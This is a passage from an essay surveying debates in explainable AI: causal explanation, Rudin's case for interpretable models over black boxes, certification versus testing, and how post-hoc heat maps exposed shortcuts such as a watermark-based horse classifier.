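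*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) showed that advice taken from the nearest counterfactual can be needlessly demanding or impossible to follow. It proposed looking instead for the smallest intervention, taking into account its effects on everything else. Karimi now extends this reasoning to the whole field and sorts its work into six questions. Two are about data (what explains its distribution, and what factors generate it), two are about models (how they turn inputs into outputs, and how their internal mechanisms work), and two are about decisions (why the model made a particular decision, and why it would decide differently for another input).

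Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that exactly matches the true causal model's prediction, and proves two theorems. The first is that anyone who has the true model can answer all six questions, provided that there are no causal loops or unmeasured common causes and that the outside influences are well defined. The second is that a model that differs from the true one in any equation, or in the probabilities of the outside influences, gives a wrong answer to at least one of the questions. The second theorem assumes that any two different models answer at least one question differently: if $\mathcal{M} \neq \hat{\mathcal{M}}$, there is a question $Q$ for which $Q(\mathcal{M}) \neq Q(\hat{\mathcal{M}})$.

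The theorems largely follow from these definitions. If the correct answer is whatever the true model predicts, then having the true model guarantees correct answers. If any two models disagree about something, then a wrong model must be wrong about something. The theorems therefore give little independent support to the claim that people's questions about AI are causal. Karimi anticipates the charge of tautology and compares the true causal model to the best classifier theoretically possible, which researchers almost never have but still try to approach. That is a reasonable defence of using an ideal as a standard, but this particular standard has to be justified by what it can do. One of Karimi's better examples is LIME, which alters features independently and so runs the model on combinations that would never occur in life. A causal model shows why the resulting explanations can be unreliable.

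The necessity theorem also applies to the six questions taken together, and some of them individually need no causal model of the world. To learn whether a lender's model would approve the same application with a higher salary typed in, someone can run the model on the changed application. A causal model is needed when the applicant asks what would happen if she actually earned more, since her savings would change too. Karimi accepts that explanations based on correlations may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies.

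### Two cultures with different needs

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Explain to Question not to Justify*, trace the confusion to two groups of researchers, which they call BLUE and RED, who use the same words for different work. The BLUE group explains decisions to users such as bank customers and patients. It cares about trust, ethics and legal rights, and its explanations have to be simple. The RED group examines models to find faults in them or learn from them. Its readers are developers and researchers, who can cope with complicated explanations but need them to be faithful. The colours come from computer security, where a blue team defends a system and a red team attacks it to find weaknesses.

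Biecek and Samek think that RED work is neglected, because recent, highly cited surveys of the field are mostly written from the user's perspective. Surveys are an indirect measure of research, though, and the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues suggests otherwise, at least for the main machine-learning conferences. Of the 617 papers, 31% dealt with explanations in terms of concepts and 19% with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the parts of a neural network that carry out its computation. These categories overlap, but much of that work examines models and isn't meant for users such as bank customers.

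The separation is more persuasive as a way to settle arguments about evaluation. Testing an explanation on the public reveals little if only developers will see it. Biecek and Samek say that reviewers' demands for user studies have made advanced debugging methods harder to publish. They would judge a method by whether it measurably benefits the people it is for.

Biecek and Samek are also suspicious of the idea of a "true explanation", and here they disagree with Karimi. When a model detects tumours in X-rays, researchers sometimes score its explanations by how closely they match a tumour outline drawn by a doctor. A mismatch may mean that the explanation is bad, or that it correctly shows the model relied on something other than the tumour, which a developer needs to know. A decision can also have several equally valid explanations, so Biecek and Samek recommend combining methods and comparing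 models that are equally accurate but work differently. They do accept testing explanations against known answers in tightly controlled experiments, which is compatible with using the artificial data that Haufe and colleagues want.

*Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025) proposes a new discipline for studying trained models. Explanation would be one of its four parts, alongside verification, control and interface design. Research on explanation would continue, but within a larger field.

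### One refused loan

The four proposals would have a researcher do different things with the question "Why did the bank refuse this loan?"

| Proposal | What the researcher specifies first | A question that could result |
|---|---|---|
| Bordt and colleagues | One precise question, and a statistic that clearly answers it | What is the smallest change to the application that would make the model approve it? |
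| Haufe and colleagues | Who is asking, what they need to know, and a formal test of a correct answer | Which of the features behind the refusal are associated with repayment? |
| Karimi | The relevant variables and how they affect each other | If the applicant earned more, what else would change, and would the model then approve her? |
| Biecek and Samek | Whether the answer is for the customer or the developer | For the customer: on what grounds could she challenge the refusal? For the developer: does the model wrongly refuse similar people? |

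Suppose the answer is that the model would have approved her if she had had a landline. Under the statistical view, this is a clear answer to a question about the model. It also satisfies the association property, since people with landlines repay more often, perhaps because they move house less. A causal model would show that installing a landline changes the decision but not the chance of repayment. Biecek and Samek's distinction explains why the same answer can be useful both to the customer, who learns of a cheap way to get a loan, and to the developer, who learns of a fault in the model.

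### Whether anyone can obtain the causal model

The causal proposal depends on information that researchers seldom have. Education and salary may be correlated because education raises pay, or because wealthy parents improve both, and data on applicants may not show which is true. Karimi acknowledges that even unlimited observations often leave several causal structures possible, and that the amount of data needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Experiments could identify the correct structure in some cases, but a bank cannot randomly assign people's salaries.

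Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) that nobody can guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. They offered methods for finding actions that are likely to succeed. One estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant, which requires knowing which variables affect which but not the exact equations. In their experiments, these methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that ignored uncertainty about the equations.

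*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) develops recommendations meant to improve the applicant's real prospects as well as the model's output, but the causal knowledge they require is hard to obtain. The version for individuals needs a complete causal model. The version for groups of similar people needs a causal diagram and the assumption that there are no hidden common causes, which is difficult to test. The paper nevertheless concludes that guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible.

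A researcher can probably draw a defensible diagram for a loan model with six familiar features and state its assumptions. With an image classifier that takes in thousands of pixels, it isn't even clear what the variables should be, and Karimi treats finding suitable concepts as a separate research problem. By contrast, developers can inspect and alter every step of a model's own computation, so in a sense they already have its causal model. But that causal model can contain billions of parts, far too many for a person to follow.

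### Whether a correct explanation is a useful one

A method can meet a formal definition without helping anyone. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of a saliency map that correctly marks a lesion on a mammogram. If the radiologist has already seen the lesion, she learns nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next.

Their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners gives some idea of how far better definitions might help. In it, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, which formal criteria would address directly. But 44% had trouble explaining the results to end users and 38% had trouble fitting explanations into their work, and a mathematical definition would not solve either problem. Only 29% had chosen their method because rigorous research supported it, while 53% mentioned ease of use or good documentation. The sample is small and may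 over-represent people who like explanations, but the results suggest that correct methods will not automatically replace convenient ones.

Haufe and colleagues address usefulness at the start of their six-step process, by asking people what they need, but no step requires checking that people do better with the finished explanation. They are wary of using human judgement to validate explanations, because experts may reject a correct explanation that points to a pattern they don't know about, and because several studies have found that explanations did not improve people's performance. Those findings are also a reason to test correct explanations, since people may misuse them too. Moshkovitz and colleagues suggest treating the usefulness of properties such as stability as a hypothesis, and checking for each task whether these properties predict that people will do it better. Guo, Ustun and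 Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, go further and would judge an explanation by the specific purpose it serves.

Formal definitions make failures easier to diagnose. If a lender's advice meets a stated definition and applicants who follow it are still refused, the lender can look for a false assumption about the applicants or a change in the model. Without a definition, the lender could not tell whether the method had failed or was never meant to help applicants.

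### What is left for lay users

Ordinary people seem to benefit least from the statistical view. Bordt and colleagues expect explanations to be useful mainly to experts, because reading them correctly takes training, as with other statistics. They make an exception for counterfactual explanations, which they think people can interpret without specialised knowledge.

Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, give reason to qualify that exception. They asked 93 people to advise Tom, an imaginary friend who wanted a higher salary. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third learned this and also received counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have predicted a higher salary if Tom had rented a penthouse. Participants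 then rated how strongly they expected each of nine factors, including an advanced degree, an office plant and expensive haircuts, to go with a higher salary, and how strongly they would recommend each to Tom as a way to earn more.

The people who saw counterfactuals recommended the factors more strongly than those who saw only the prediction, although they did not rate those factors as significantly better predictors of salary. They had apparently taken a statement about the system as advice about the world. The effect was fairly small, but it appeared again in a second experiment with 271 people. There, Tešić and Hahn also showed some participants a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations and that the explanations did not identify causes. With the note, recommendations fell to about the level of the prediction-only group. The participants were giving only hypothetical advice,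 but they made the same kind of mistake that people make with p-values, even though the explanations had a clear interpretation.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) found a similar pattern with applications for a higher credit-card limit. They interviewed nine people about SHAP values, counterfactuals and curves showing how one applicant's score would change as a single feature varied. Participants generally understood what each explanation showed, but when they needed information it did not show, they often made up an answer without realising it, for instance by judging a feature's importance from the shape of its curve. Giving them more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct this.

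Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people when an explanation cannot answer their question, says why, and provides another that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot significantly improved participants' ability to recognise unsupported conclusions from SHAP values and from the curves. Bordt and colleagues ask researchers to do something similar, but here the software shows users the limits when they matter. Lay users may therefore need less training than the comparison with statistics suggests, if designers build some of that expertise into the explanations. The study tested whether participants understood the explanations, but not whether they would make better decisions about credit.

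## The case that black boxes should be avoided or tested, not explained

All four proposals in the previous section leave room for explaining black boxes, but two other groups of critics would mostly abandon such explanations. One group would replace the black box with an interpretable model whenever the stakes are high, so that nobody needs a separate explanation. The other would keep the black box and rely on thorough tests of how well it works.

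### Why an explanation must sometimes be wrong

The computer scientist Rudin made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She argued, before Afroogh and colleagues did, that a simpler imitation of a black box can never be perfect. If it were, a hospital could use the imitation and discard the original.

The differences between an imitation and the model do more harm because users don't know where they are. If an imitation matches a lending model for 90% of applicants, a loan officer reading one applicant's explanation cannot tell whether that applicant is among the other 10%. Afroogh and colleagues add that imitations tend to be least accurate near the model's cutoff, where an applicant only just passes or fails. People are most likely to want an explanation in those cases.

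An imitation can also get the outputs right for the wrong reasons. Many US courts use COMPAS, a commercial scoring system with a secret formula, to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin thinks the inference was mistaken. COMPAS doesn't appear to follow a straight-line formula, so a straight-line imitation could have attributed to race an effect that came from age or criminal history, which are both correlated with race. She would rather call such imitations "summaries of predictions", which is close to the view Bordt and colleagues later took.

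Other explanations leave out too much to be informative. Rudin shows two heat maps for a photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". The maps look almost identical. They show which part of the picture the network used, but not how it used it.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is strongest against explanations that imitate the model. A counterfactual explanation instead makes a single claim, such as that the model would have approved a loan if the applicant had owed $1,000 less, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, including that they don't help anyone combine the model's output with facts missing from the data.

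### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is also Rudin's main example of an unnecessary black box. It uses more than 130 items of information. She compares it with a model that fits in a few lines:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
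- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On data from Broward County, Florida, this model and COMPAS made both kinds of mistake, false alarms and missed arrests, at similar rates. A program called CORELS found the rules by looking for the list that minimises

$$\frac{\text{people misclassified}}{\text{all people}} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

on the training data. The number $\lambda$ is the price of an extra rule. If it is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to check one by one, but CORELS relies on theorems that eliminate most of them, and it found the best list in under a minute.

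A short list has practical advantages too. If the people who fill in the COMPAS survey get 1% of its 130 entries wrong, and the mistakes are independent, then $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%, of the surveys contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge, which judges are supposed to take into account themselves. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a rule list, they could see the omission.

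The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because COMPAS is an unusual black box. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it. Courts may therefore not need a secret model, but they might still do better with a complex one. Rudin addresses that possibility by citing other research, in which standard machine-learning methods and interpretable ones predicted reoffending about equally well.

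### Sets of equally accurate models

Rudin has a general reason to expect such results. Take the most accurate model available for some dataset, and collect every model that is nearly as accurate:

$$R_\varepsilon = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \varepsilon \,\}$$

Here $F$ is the family of models being considered, $L$ measures a model's error, $f^*$ is the best model, and $\varepsilon$ is the extra error one is willing to accept. Rudin calls this collection a Rashomon set. Finite data often cannot single out one best model, so the set may be large. The larger and more varied it is, the more likely it is to contain a model simple enough to understand. Very different methods often reach about the same accuracy on the same data, which suggests large sets are common.

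This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists or that anyone can find it. Rudin presents it as a theory, and she has some practical evidence for it. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on FICO's data.

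In an earlier project, Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. Switching algorithms changed performance by at most 1%, but reading the models led the team to errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In a project like this, interpretability increases accuracy. Rudin therefore objects to a chart in DARPA's call for proposals, drawn without units or data, that showed accuracy falling as explainability rose.

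### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a project from the mid-1990s that provides a different reason for wanting to see a model's rule. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, meaning an 86% probability that it would give a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. Logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77, but the team chose it anyway.

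It did so because of a third model, which produced readable rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would withdraw the treatment that had kept these patients alive.

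In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana says that high accuracy on test data wasn't enough to trust the neural network. The test patients had received the same treatment as the training patients, so the asthma rule made predictions about them more accurate. The team knew several ways to correct how a neural network handled asthma, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive especially intensive care, so a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

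Caruana and colleagues later returned to the project's data with a more flexible kind of interpretable model, called a GA²M:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i \neq j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one feature, such as age, raises or lowers the predicted risk. Each $f_{ij}$ does the same for a pair of features and can be drawn as a heat map. The model adds up these contributions, and $g$ is a fixed function that links the total to a probability. Doctors can inspect every graph and delete or redraw any that would be dangerous. The new model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. It had learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps because patients with those conditions also receive earlier or more intensive care.

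The paper compared this model with four others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The figures are AUC scores.

| Model | Can people read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single features only | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA²M | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
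| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The GA²M had the best score on the first task and nearly tied for the best on the second, but it is harder to follow than three rules. The pneumonia model has 56 graphs, and a doctor who approves each one may still struggle to predict their combined result. In some experiments, people given an interpretable model have made no better decisions than people given a black box.

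Whether the asthma rule is a mistake depends on the model's use. In the slides for *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) describes the unrepaired model as good for a health insurer, which wants to know how patients will fare under the care they normally get. The model needs repair only when a hospital uses it to decide on that care. No accuracy score could distinguish the two uses, because the data and predictions are the same.

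### Where the accuracy gap remains

Black boxes have improved since those comparisons. Two results from 2025 on tabular data (data with named columns, such as age and income) are mixed. Kruschel and colleagues, in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on artificial tables, outperformed earlier methods on datasets of up to 10,000 rows. Black boxes like TabPFN could reopen an accuracy gap with interpretable models that had nearly closed. A bank can check whether they do in its case by testing both kinds of model on its own data.

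Images are harder, because a pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group built networks that compare parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures, such as a blue jay's head, and classify the new picture by adding up the similarities. She reports that they were about as accurate as the networks they were based on. The similarities determine the classification, so the explanation is faithful in that respect. But a neural network still calculates them, and it may rate two heads as similar for reasons a person would not recognise.

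Nobody has found an interpretable equivalent of a language model. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, still prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they grant that many modern models have no known interpretable form and that post-hoc methods are often the only way to understand them. In 2018 Rudin wrote that she had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her experience was mainly in medicine, criminal justice, energy and finance, often with tabular data.

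This concession doesn't undermine Rudin's policy proposals. She suggested that the law could forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be. Either rule would affect companies that sell bail scores, and possibly credit scores, far more than companies that make language models. Rudin expects resistance, since a company can't charge for each prediction if anyone can work it out from three published rules. Interpretable models also take more expertise and computing power to build, although she thinks this burden is smaller than the harm of a flawed decision about someone's parole or treatment.

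When a black box is more accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for interpretability. *Data over dialogue* (Hatherley, 2025) describes an argument that insisting on accuracy can itself be a "lethal prejudice", because an interpretable model might do more for patients' health than a more accurate black box. Patients' health depends on what doctors do with a prediction as well as on whether it is right.

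### The case for testing alone

The other group of critics points out that medicine has long used treatments that nobody understood. The ethicist Alex London observed in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that nobody is yet sure why lithium stabilises mood. This seems to imply, as *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) spells out, that if doctors can justify prescribing a drug by its results, they can justify relying on a generally reliable AI system in the same way.

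In 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described a cancer patient choosing between a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate and a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate that cannot explain how it works. He asked whether people would want the AI surgeon to be illegal. The University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives* reports another of his examples, that people can read a handwritten number but cannot explain how they recognised it. He suggests that if we accept this from people, it is less troubling in a machine.

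The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). Like Lipton, she thought "interpretability" was ill-defined, and she argued that people usually want it as a means to other things, such as justified confidence in the outputs or freedom from discrimination. They may be able to get these without it. For instance, an auditor who suspects that a hiring model discriminates can compare its decisions about men and women without following its calculations.

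Rudin disagrees about discrimination. She told the outlet Gulan in January 2026 that people cannot even detect bias properly unless the model is interpretable. The COMPAS dispute partly supports both of them. Anyone with the scores can compare them across racial groups without knowing the formula. But without the formula, ProPublica and its critics could not settle whether a difference came from race itself or from age and criminal history, which matters to anyone trying to fix the difference.

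*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) recommended rigorous validation in place of explanations for individual patients. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) summarises their view that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour, but that a doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of one prediction is sensible. If a heat map highlights the kidney in a scan, she may assume that the model recognised a kidney, when it could have responded to something else in the same place. Cinà and colleagues accept this for images but not for medical records, where each feature has a plain meaning. A doctor who learns that a prediction rests on body-mass index and blood glucose can check that against her own knowledge.

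### Certification in place of explanation

Ghassemi is also one of the nearly 50 researchers behind the paper by Afroogh and colleagues, which develops the case for testing into a programme. It extends the argument about imperfect imitations. Because the imitation, $M_2$, never completely matches the black box, $M_1$, people supposedly need a third model, $M_3$, to explain how the two are related, then a fourth to explain the third, and so on endlessly.

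This extra step is weak. A lender can run both models on the same applicants and count how often they agree, without needing $M_3$. Agreement wouldn't prove that the models work the same way, as the COMPAS case illustrates, but the lender could use it to judge how far to trust $M_2$ as a guide to the outputs.

The practical proposal doesn't depend on the regress. Afroogh and colleagues want experts in each subject to verify and certify AI systems, much as medicine does with drugs and doctors. Patients take paracetamol although its mechanism is still only partly understood, because trials have established that it works and because they trust the doctor or pharmacist who recommends it. In the same way, a non-expert could rely on an AI system that qualified people had checked. The proposal has eight steps:

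1. Build regular feedback from experts into the system.
2. Design interfaces that suit those experts' needs.
3. Choose the training data together with them.
4. Develop standard tests for each subject.
5. Set up review panels with their own criteria.
6. Issue certificates that record performance under controlled conditions.
7. Keep records of accuracy across different settings.
8. Maintain networks of experts who can challenge the outputs.

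For AI agents, which choose their own tools and steps, they also recommend tamper-resistant logs and rules that software enforces while the agent runs.

This position is less extreme than Krishnan's. Afroogh and colleagues still prefer a simple, interpretable model where one performs adequately, and they want developers to keep studying the insides of complex ones. They object to presenting the results to users as the reasons for a decision. They also reject expert approval of explanations as a compromise, since approval would not make an unfaithful explanation faithful.

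The proposal combines two different kinds of checking. Experts can verify a single output before anyone acts on it, or certify that a system is usually right. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* defends the first kind, arguing that a doctor may use a black box when she can independently confirm its answer, as a writer can confirm a spelling checker's correction. This works well for a diagnosis the doctor overlooked but can test for, but not for a prediction that a patient has a 12% risk of dying, because one patient's outcome can't confirm it.

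Predictions of that sort allow only general certification, which helps little when the doctor and the system disagree. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) calls this a problem of reconciliation, in which a doctor who can't follow the system's reasoning has no rational way to resolve the disagreement. She may know that the system is right 90% of the time, but not whether it has accounted for the symptom that worries her. An interpretable model would at least let her see whether that symptom was among its inputs.

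### What tests can miss

In December 2017, at a symposium in Long Beach, California, supporters of the two positions debated whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues collected the symposium's papers in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), and NeurIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) lists three of the speakers. LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, argued that interpretability wasn't necessary, according to *now andy hear one* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog.

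A reader's comment under the post summarizes the arguments. LeCun's main point was that testing is what ultimately matters. He described how drug trials proceed in stages and stop if too many patients die, and noted that people used aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana brought up the asthma rule and argued that people can find faults in the testing only if they can interpret the results. LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful. The post itself suggests that the need for interpretation depends on the subject. A program that plays Go can easily play endless test games, so there is little reason to interpret it. In medicine, getting new data may be expensive or lead to deaths.

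Careful testing catches many faults even when no one can see the model's rule. Rudin told Gulan about a model that its makers called nearly perfect at predicting whether embryos would implant, although their data included many easy cases that needed no AI. If 800 of 1,000 embryos are easy and the model gets them all right, it can be 90% accurate overall while doing no better than chance on the 200 hard ones. This is a good reason to distrust a company's headline figure, but the remedy is to test the model on the hard cases alone.

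Testing can also expose shortcuts. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a particular type of machine and had nothing to do with the patient's lungs. This shortcut would tend to raise accuracy on X-rays from the same hospitals, but a fall in accuracy on X-rays from elsewhere could expose it. Rudin, who wants people to stop explaining black boxes, believes that an interpretable model would have revealed the problem, but she concedes that a post-hoc explanation would have too.

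Changing conditions weaken the comparison with drugs. Aspirin has worked in much the same way for decades, but a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital buys new X-ray equipment. A certificate describes performance only at the time of the test. Regular retesting would help, and Afroogh and colleagues ask for continuing records of accuracy, but a hospital may still discover the problem only after a run of wrong predictions about real patients. Someone who knows that the model relies on the type of X-ray machine can predict the drop before the new equipment arrives.

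Cinà and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose between testing a model and understanding it, since developers can do both. Trials are slow and expensive, and often involve unrepresentative patients. If an explanation shows that a model is medically implausible, developers can discard it before a trial begins. Cinà and colleagues also question the comparison with drugs, noting that hospitals let only trained specialists operate X-ray machines because operators need to understand how the machines can fail.

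The asthma rule is the hardest case for those who would rely on testing. A model that follows it scores better on ordinary tests, and even a trial on real patients could miss the problem. Suppose that 5% of pneumonia patients have asthma, and that a hospital starts using a model to decide whom to admit. Deaths fall from 10% to 9.5% among patients without asthma, but rise from 5% to 8% among those with it. Overall, deaths fall from 9.75% to about 9.4%, so the trial is a success. The researchers would discover the harm only if they analysed the patients with asthma separately, and they would need a reason to choose asthma out of dozens of features. If they could read the model, they would see the asthma rule and have that reason.

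Reading a rule also has limits. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because it contradicted what they knew. A false rule that agreed with medical opinion would have looked fine to them, and only a test could have exposed it. Tests, however, don't explain individual decisions. A refused loan applicant who learns that the lender's model is 95% accurate still doesn't know why it refused her, or whether it used a wrong figure for her income. Some philosophers think she has a moral claim to an answer.

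The two camps disagree about how many dangerous errors good testing misses but someone who can see the model's rules would find. The asthma case shows that some exist. To learn whether they are common enough to justify giving up accuracy, researchers could have one team test a set of models and another team read them, then compare the errors each team finds.

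## The case that explanations already help developers and scientists

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can point to cases where an explanation exposed a fault that ordinary tests had missed. Their strongest evidence comes from experts examining models, such as developers looking for errors and scientists trying to learn something new from a model. Unlike a refused loan applicant, these experts can usually test what an explanation suggests with further experiments.

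### The horse classifier and the watermark

The best-known case comes from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The paper compares two image classifiers that recognised 20 kinds of object in PASCAL VOC, a public benchmark of photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of an image statistically before classifying it. They were about equally good at finding horses: the network scored 81.6 out of 100 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.5.

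The researchers then made heat maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a feature-attribution method. LRP starts with the model's output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the share that unit $j$ has received, and $z_{ij}$ is how much unit $i$ contributed to unit $j$. If a unit has a share of 10 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 2, they receive 6 and 4. Each unit passes on its whole share, so the pixels' scores add up to the model's output.

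The network's heat maps highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a copyright watermark. When the researchers checked the photographs, they found similar watermarks on about a fifth of the horse pictures, which nobody had noticed in almost a decade.

The researchers edited the pictures to check that the watermark mattered. When they removed it from a photograph of a horse, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted it onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier labelled the car a horse. These edits confirmed the fault that the heat map had suggested, so the case is convincing even to someone who doubts that LRP is faithful.

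The Fisher vector classifier scored about 80 on horses in testing but no more than 60 on any other animal. A developer might have found that gap suspicious and investigated, but she could not have worked out from the scores that the problem was in the corner of the picture.

Inspecting thousands of heat maps by hand is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed SpRAy, a program that groups similar heat maps for a person to examine. It found four groups for the horse pictures. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted watermarks, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

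SpRAy also led them to a fault in the neural network that they had missed when they checked the heat maps themselves. The network accepted only square images, so the software filled in the borders of other pictures. In pictures of aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the filling strongly affected the network's output.

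Researchers chose these examples to demonstrate their own methods on research models. The examples show that explanations can uncover faults that nobody suspected, but not how often this happens.

### When nobody suspects the shortcut

A more systematic test gave less encouraging results. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models to use shortcuts, so that they knew what a correct explanation should highlight. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to classify X-rays by bone age. Other models learned to rely on a different cue, either a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as faulty if adding its cue to other images switched the prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the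 time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

Feature attributions worked fairly well when the developer knew what to look for and the cue was easy to see. On tagged hand X-rays, heat maps from four methods had similarities of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. But the maps also tended to highlight the tag when a normal model didn't rely on it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. A developer could therefore conclude that a model used a shortcut when it didn't. When the cue was a blurred background, the methods performed poorly even if the developer knew about the blur.

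A developer who doesn't know about a shortcut may examine only images that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty and normal models' explanations for such images and concluded that nothing in them would alert her to the shortcut. However, the two models' explanations did differ for three of the four attribution methods, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But a developer normally has only one model and no normal version to compare it with.

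They also ran a user study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them received a warning about possible shortcuts. The study compared AI-only support with three kinds of explanation:

- SmoothGrad, a saliency map with less visual noise than a plain one
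- TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names, such as stripes
- influence functions, which pick out the training examples that most affected a prediction

| Median rating | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only support | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
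| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues emphasise that participants clearly rejected the faulty model only when they had both a warning and TCAV. This is a serious failure for a tool meant to find unknown faults. Still, the explanations had some effect without a warning. People who saw only predictions rated both models 4, while those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the normal model 4 and the faulty one 3. A developer who doubts a model, even without rejecting it, can investigate further.

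*Post hoc Explanations* also prompted a reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which offers a different way to compare explanation methods when the shortcut is unknown and suggests that some may be effective after all.

The watermark case fits these results if one considers which images the developer examines. When a fifth of the horse pictures have a watermark, a random sample of ten will include at least one watermarked picture about 89% of the time. A developer who looks at explanations for many training images can therefore find a visible shortcut she never suspected. She is much more likely to miss a shortcut that is rare or, like a blurred background, hard to see.

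### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

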